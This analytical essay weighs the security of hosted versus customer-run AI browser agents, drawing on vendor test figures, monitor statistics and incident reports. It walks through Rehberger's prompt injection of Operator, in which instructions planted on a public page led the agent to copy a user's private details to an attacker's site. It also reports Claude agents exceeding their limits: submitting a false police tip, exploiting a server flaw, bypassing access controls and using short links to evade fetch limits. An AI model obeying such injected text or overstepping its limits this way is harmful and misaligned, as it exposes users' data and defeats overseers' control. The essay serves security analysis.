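Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares its Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The appeals court didn't choose between these comparisons.

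Identifying an agent and letting the website block it are separate issues. Identification would help a shop investigate fraud or limit an agent that seems to be hijacked. But it would also let the shop exclude a competitor, so developers have a reason not to identify their agents as long as shops can block any agent they recognise. ChatGPT's cloud browser identifies itself, and Amazon's site rejected it in Shlok's test. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block agents from OpenAI and Google.

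### Many users' sessions at one company

Hosting keeps a hijacked agent away from the user's own computer, but it also puts many people's live sessions in one company's systems. If a million users each left four sites signed in, the provider would hold four million live sessions. Attackers would put far more effort into stealing those than into breaking into one user's laptop.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows the trade-off. Suppose a million people run agents in their own browsers, and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year of an attacker stealing their sessions:

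1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 people affected in an average year

Now suppose they all use one hosted service instead, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a breach that exposes everyone:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 people affected per year on average

In this example, hosting is ten times safer on average, but all of its losses fall in rare years when a million people lose something. If the provider's chance of a breach were above 1 in 100, hosting would be worse on average as well.

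Hosted and local agents have overlapping risks. A provider can keep users' sessions separate, so that a breach exposes only some of them. Local agents can also fail together, because a flaw in a popular extension affects everyone who has installed it. A malicious page could hijack either kind of agent through prompt injection, wherever the sessions are stored.

A provider has security staff and can fix its hosted browsers without waiting for users to install an update. If it discovered a breach, it could probably delete the saved cookies, although websites might still accept copies the attacker had already taken. With local agents, each customer has to install updates, restrict accounts and notice when something goes wrong. A bank can probably do this well, but the bookkeeper's firm may have nobody responsible for it. The firm would usually be safer with a hosted browser, provided the bookkeeper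 signs in only to the sites a task needs and clears the logins afterwards.

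## What tests and incidents show

The comparison between a million users' own browsers and one hosted service used invented breach rates. OpenAI and Anthropic have measured how often smaller failures happen, such as an agent making a harmful mistake, accepting a harmful task or following an injected instruction. Most of these figures come from a company testing its own model, often with some or all of the product's safeguards turned off.

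### Mistakes and confirmations

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI gave its model 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, with no safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. In the other five, which were harder to undo or potentially serious, the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed labels from batches of emails by mistake, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and ordered the wrong food.

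With only 100 tasks, the true error rate could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. If the 90% reduction that OpenAI credited to confirmations applied evenly, serious errors would fall from 5% of tasks to 0.5%. But a confirmation helps only if the user notices the problem. Most people would probably spot a stranger's name on an email, but they might approve a medication reminder without checking the date.

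In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent paused in 91.0% of the cases that called for a confirmation, about as often as the two versions of Operator, which scored 90.8% and 92.1% on the same test. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because the test often counted correct behavior as a failure. The agent did much better on the actions that matter most, asking before every financial transaction, every change to file permissions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

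These tests measure how often the model asks for confirmation, and a developer who uses the same model should get much of that behaviour. They don't measure whether the developer's app shows the request to anyone. When OpenAI offered Operator's model to developers, its testers looked for missed confirmations and for mistakes outside the browser. They concluded that the safeguards helped, but that mistakes and misuse by developers were still possible. They also found that the model worked best in an isolated browser.

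### Harmful requests

Operator refused nearly all the illicit tasks in OpenAI's tests, but newer products aren't always stricter. ChatGPT agent, which came later, refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 92% for the first version of Operator and 98% for the o3 version.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a test of 112 harmful computer-use tasks in a sandbox. They covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Anthropic ran the models without added safeguards:

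| Model | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.70% |

Opus 5 accepted about 7 of 112 tasks, compared with about 20 for Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement was on requests to compile information about private individuals or produce fraudulent documents.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports the opposite result. Anthropic tested the model as an agent in Claude Code and computer-use settings, again without production safeguards. It helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. A customer who upgrades for better performance may therefore need stronger checks of their own.

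Models can also behave worse when they operate a screen than when they chat. The Decoder quoted Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 showed some kinds of misuse on graphical user interfaces (GUIs) that were rare or absent in text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was "likely less effective in GUI settings". Chat tests may therefore make a computer-use agent look safer than it is, whether the provider hosts it or the customer runs it.

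Refusal tests are weak evidence about the host because the refusal comes from the model. They measure neither the protection a provider can add by screening requests, blocking websites and reviewing accounts, nor the scale of misuse. In March 2025, OpenAI predicted that developer access could allow automated spam or fraud in greater volumes, and it expanded its monitoring of API use in response.

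Providers also publish threat reports on the misuse they detect, but these are a poor basis for comparing hosted and customer-run agents. Suppose 100 people misuse hosted agents and another 100 misuse customer-run agents. If the provider detects 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, its report would make misuse of hosted agents look four times as common. These reports can show that a type of misuse happens, but not where it is most common unless the provider also estimates how much it missed.

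### Prompt injection in OpenAI's early tests

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model. The model followed the injection in 62% of them with no mitigations, in 47% with instructions in the prompt, and in 23% in its final version, or about 7 scenarios. OpenAI examined these cases by hand and found only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

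OpenAI's May 2025 update reported a rate of 20% for the o3 version. On a set this small, the improvement is about one scenario.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI grouped attacks by goal. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted in the visual browser without monitors or confirmations.

| Goal of the attack | First Operator model | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent follow irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
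| Steal data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Make the agent fetch private data and send it out | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was the best at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but it failed a third of the tests in which the attack required it to find private data, as in the attack the bookkeeper faced. The product had several other layers of protection, so its users were safer than these figures suggest. A developer who ran a similar model without a monitor or confirmations would have had only the model's own resistance to protect against these attacks.

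#### The monitor's false alarms

OpenAI tested Operator's monitor on 77 injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The monitor caught 76, a recall of 99%. Its precision was 90%, so about one in ten of its warnings in this test was false.

The monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 screens from normal use, or about 1 in 300. If errors were spread evenly, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm.

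The 90% precision figure depends on how common attacks are. Suppose Operator's users generate a million screens and 1 in 10,000 contains an attack:

- attacks caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alarms: 999,900 × 46 ÷ 13,704 ≈ 3,356

Users would see about 34 false alarms for each real attack. After a few, many would probably click "continue" without reading the warning, so even a monitor with excellent test results can depend on a user who isn't paying attention.

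The monitor's recall was also measured on a system in which OpenAI's software could inspect the agent's screen as the agent worked, so the result doesn't apply to a customer's agent that returns only some of its screens.

### Multiplying the failure rates

An attack on a hosted agent has to fool the model and also get past the monitor. The simplest estimate of how often this happens multiplies the two failure rates. For Operator, the model followed 7 of 31 injections and the monitor missed 1 of 77:

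7/31 × 1/77 = 0.226 × 0.013 ≈ 0.003

About 3 attacks in 1,000 would succeed, before counting confirmations and watch mode.

This is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning the monitor is no more likely to miss an attack that fools the model than one that doesn't. There are good reasons to doubt this. An instruction that looks like a normal part of the task, such as a request to verify an email address before booking, might fool both. Both are AI systems and may have learned similar weaknesses. An attacker can also test many versions and use only those that get past both.

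The combined failure rate could range from zero, if no attack that the monitor missed succeeded against the model, to the monitor's full miss rate of 1.3%, if all of them did. OpenAI reported that the one attack the monitor missed in its test did not succeed against Operator, but a single miss is far too little evidence to estimate how often both would fail.

The two rates also came from different sets of attacks, and both can change. Before its one-day update, the monitor caught 79% of attacks and missed 21%. Multiplying that 21% by the 22.6% attack success rate gives 4.7%, or 47 successful attacks in 1,000. If every attack the monitor missed also succeeded against the agent, the number would be 210.

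#### Measuring the layers together

A better method is to attack the whole system. Anthropic did this for browser use with an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The company tested four models with no safeguards, with earlier safeguards and with improved ones. The last column below divides the result with improved safeguards by the result with none, to estimate the share of otherwise successful attacks that still worked.

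| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 18% |

The earlier safeguards stopped only about 5% of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than 80%. If the improved safeguards had missed only 1.3% of attacks, as Operator's monitor did in its own test, and their failures had been independent of the model's, the combined attack success rate would have been about 0.1% instead of 1.4%. Anthropic's safeguards were a different system from Operator's monitor, so this doesn't prove that the failures overlap. But it is a good reason not to estimate the risk to a user by multiplying a model's attack success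 rate by a monitor's miss rate.

These results are also the best evidence here for the value of the provider's safeguards, because the model is the same within each row. Anthropic added the improved safeguards after the first preview of its browser extension, which runs on the user's device. A provider can therefore offer much of this protection without hosting the browser, as long as its own software carries out the actions.

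### Results from 2026

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often on a graphical system than in a restricted coding environment, where all 200 failed. On the graphical system without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

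Repeated attempts aren't independent either, and this can help the defender. If every try had a separate 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached 79% after only eight tries:

1 − 0.822⁸ = 0.79

In the test it took about 200. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack, while in others almost every attack failed. A customer who looks only at the average could therefore miss a few pages or tasks on which the agent is very easy to hijack.

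Five months later, Anthropic reported much lower rates for Opus 5 on a different test. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, had built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Participants in a public competition looked for attacks that would make agents do things that are hard to reverse, such as leak private data, destroy files or make payments. The competition had 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The final test used 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models.

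| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 on a single attempt was 0.2%. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards. The other companies' models may have had some, which should have favoured them if it had any effect. Anthropic did not consider the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comparable, because participants had developed attacks against that model during the competition.

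The table combines several kinds of agent, so it doesn't give a separate rate for computer use. It also leaves out newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The attacks come from a fixed collection, so the results don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who designs new attacks for each of them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described an even better result for browser agents, in which attacks failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, their true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for what the testers missed, so they could succeed more often.

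Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. Anthropic still warned that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. This warning and the model's lower refusal rate suggest that customers should repeat their own tests with each new model, even within one company's series.

Better models also leave less for a provider's safeguards to prevent. Suppose a set of safeguards lets through 18% of the attacks that fool a model. The safeguards would prevent about 66 successes per 1,000 attacks on a model that follows 8% of them, but fewer than two on a model that follows 0.2%. If the new results hold up against real attackers, the gap between hosted and customer-run agents should shrink for prompt injection, although customers who choose a weaker or cheaper model would still depend heavily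 on the safeguards.

### Rehberger's attack on Operator

In early 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to hijack Operator, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*. He put instructions on a public page where strangers can post and asked Operator to look at the page. Operator followed the instructions, opening a website where his test account was signed in, copying private contact details and entering them on a page he controlled.

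The attack worked with accounts at several sites, including Booking.com and The Guardian. It avoided the buttons that usually made Operator ask for confirmation. When Rehberger tried to make Operator change an account by pressing an update button, it almost always asked first. In one early test, Operator changed his GitHub status without asking, but he couldn't reproduce that.

Some of his tests triggered the monitor. When he tried again a few days later with refined versions of the attack, they often worked. He concluded that the defences made an attack less likely to succeed but did not rule it out. He also noticed that they tended to activate just before a dangerous action, after the agent had already started following the attacker's instructions.

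Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published. The demonstrations kept working reliably for about two more weeks, then stopped. OpenAI didn't tell him what it had changed.

OpenAI ran the browser and the monitor, yet one person with a subscription could steal data from a signed-in account. Hosting also let OpenAI stop the known attack for everyone. But this took much longer than the monitor's one-day update, so hosting makes quick fixes possible but doesn't guarantee them.

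The case can't show how common such attacks are, because Rehberger chose his targets and adjusted the wording until the attack worked. Nor can it show that a customer-run agent would have done better, because the same model in a developer's browser could have followed the same instructions, and the developer might have had no monitor. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that Rehberger later hijacked a coding agent running Opus 5 with its automatic safeguards turned on.

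### Separating the host from everything else

None of these tests keeps the model fixed and changes only who hosts the agent. Anthropic's browser test comes closest, but it changes the safeguards. The Opus 4.6 results compare a coding environment with a graphical one. Comparing Operator with developer-run agents would have been a poor test after May 2025, because OpenAI moved Operator to o3 and left developers on the older model. If Operator had caused less harm, the better model could have been the reason.

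A fair experiment would run the same version of a model in both arrangements, with the same instructions, test websites and logins. It would record how often the agent followed an attack, how often harm resulted and how long it took someone to notice. It would also need many attacks, because attacks on the newest models rarely succeed. Distinguishing an attack success rate of 2% from one of 1% would take about 2,300 attacks in each arrangement (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). This is feasible, since Anthropic used between 2,200 and 3,200 attacks for each result in its browser test.

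Even then, the answer would depend on which customer took part. A developer who copied a sample program would give a very different picture of customer-run agents than a bank with its own security team would. The most useful test would include both, because two customers could easily differ more from each other than the average customer differs from the provider.

### Anthropic's agents on real websites

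An incident at Anthropic provides a different kind of evidence because the company ran the agents and had access to their records. On July 18, 2026, it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

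The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached the department. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notification to October 7, 81 days after the tip was submitted.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a report that the company took more than two months to discover what had happened. If so, it learned of the tip after September 18 and told the police within about three weeks.

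A hosted agent's records can be available for months before anyone finds a problem in them. The provider had to look at the right run and recognise that a completed form was an error. An automated check for crashes or hacking may count a submitted form as a success.

#### Four kinds of unintended action

Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published a wider account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the cases into four groups:

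- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check much of the account. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

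Fortune reported that in another case Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website, but submitted them anyway. Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", because Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task within it, without an attacker hijacking the agent. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR developer forum, the cases Anthropic described in detail came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms.

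In the link-shortening cases, Anthropic controlled the fetch tool and had put limits on it, but the limits didn't account for short links that lead to a different address. A provider can make the same kind of mistake in its rules as a customer. Whichever of them runs the agent, the software has to check both the address the model requests and the final destination.

According to the summary, Anthropic also thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so an agent that behaves well only when every boundary is written down would be unsafe in most offices.

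These incidents don't establish an error rate for hosted products because the account doesn't say how many runs Anthropic examined, and evaluations differ from a product such as ChatGPT Work, where a user might see a confirmation before the agent submits a form. Anthropic has published one rate for a related problem. During internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That is fewer than 100 per million, but a large provider's agents can produce millions of outputs a day.

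#### Searching hundreds of millions of records

Anthropic had already learned how hard it can be to find a bad run. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

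Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It used an AI agent to find the relevant ones, but the agent missed a group that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that group in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. That incident had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

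The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published this result on September 9, before it reportedly discovered the police tip. The search did not uncover the tip, perhaps because it did not cover the Haiku run, or because it was looking for much more serious events and treated the tip as too minor.

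A customer would have far fewer records to search than a provider with millions of unrelated tasks. Unlike the provider, the customer would also usually know what the correct result looks like, as with the insurer checking its 30 invoices.

#### When another organisation ran the test

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic later analysed the model's behaviour.

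The figure of 9 in 43 comes from a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately turned on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off, so it is not an estimate for everyday computer use. The exercise shows that an outside organisation can detect and report failures in agents it runs, but this organisation was an expert tester reviewing 43 runs, and few customers would examine their agents as closely.

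#### Stopping the next one

In response to the incidents, Anthropic changed its training and added checks that run before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

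The new classifier might not have stopped the police tip, because Claude was supposed to work on real webpages that day, so its internet access was expected, and submitting a form is normal for a browser agent. Turning off internet access would have stopped the tip, but that isn't possible for a product that has to use real websites. A simpler rule, under which the harness held every form submission until a person approved it, could have worked on July 18 without anyone searching the records.
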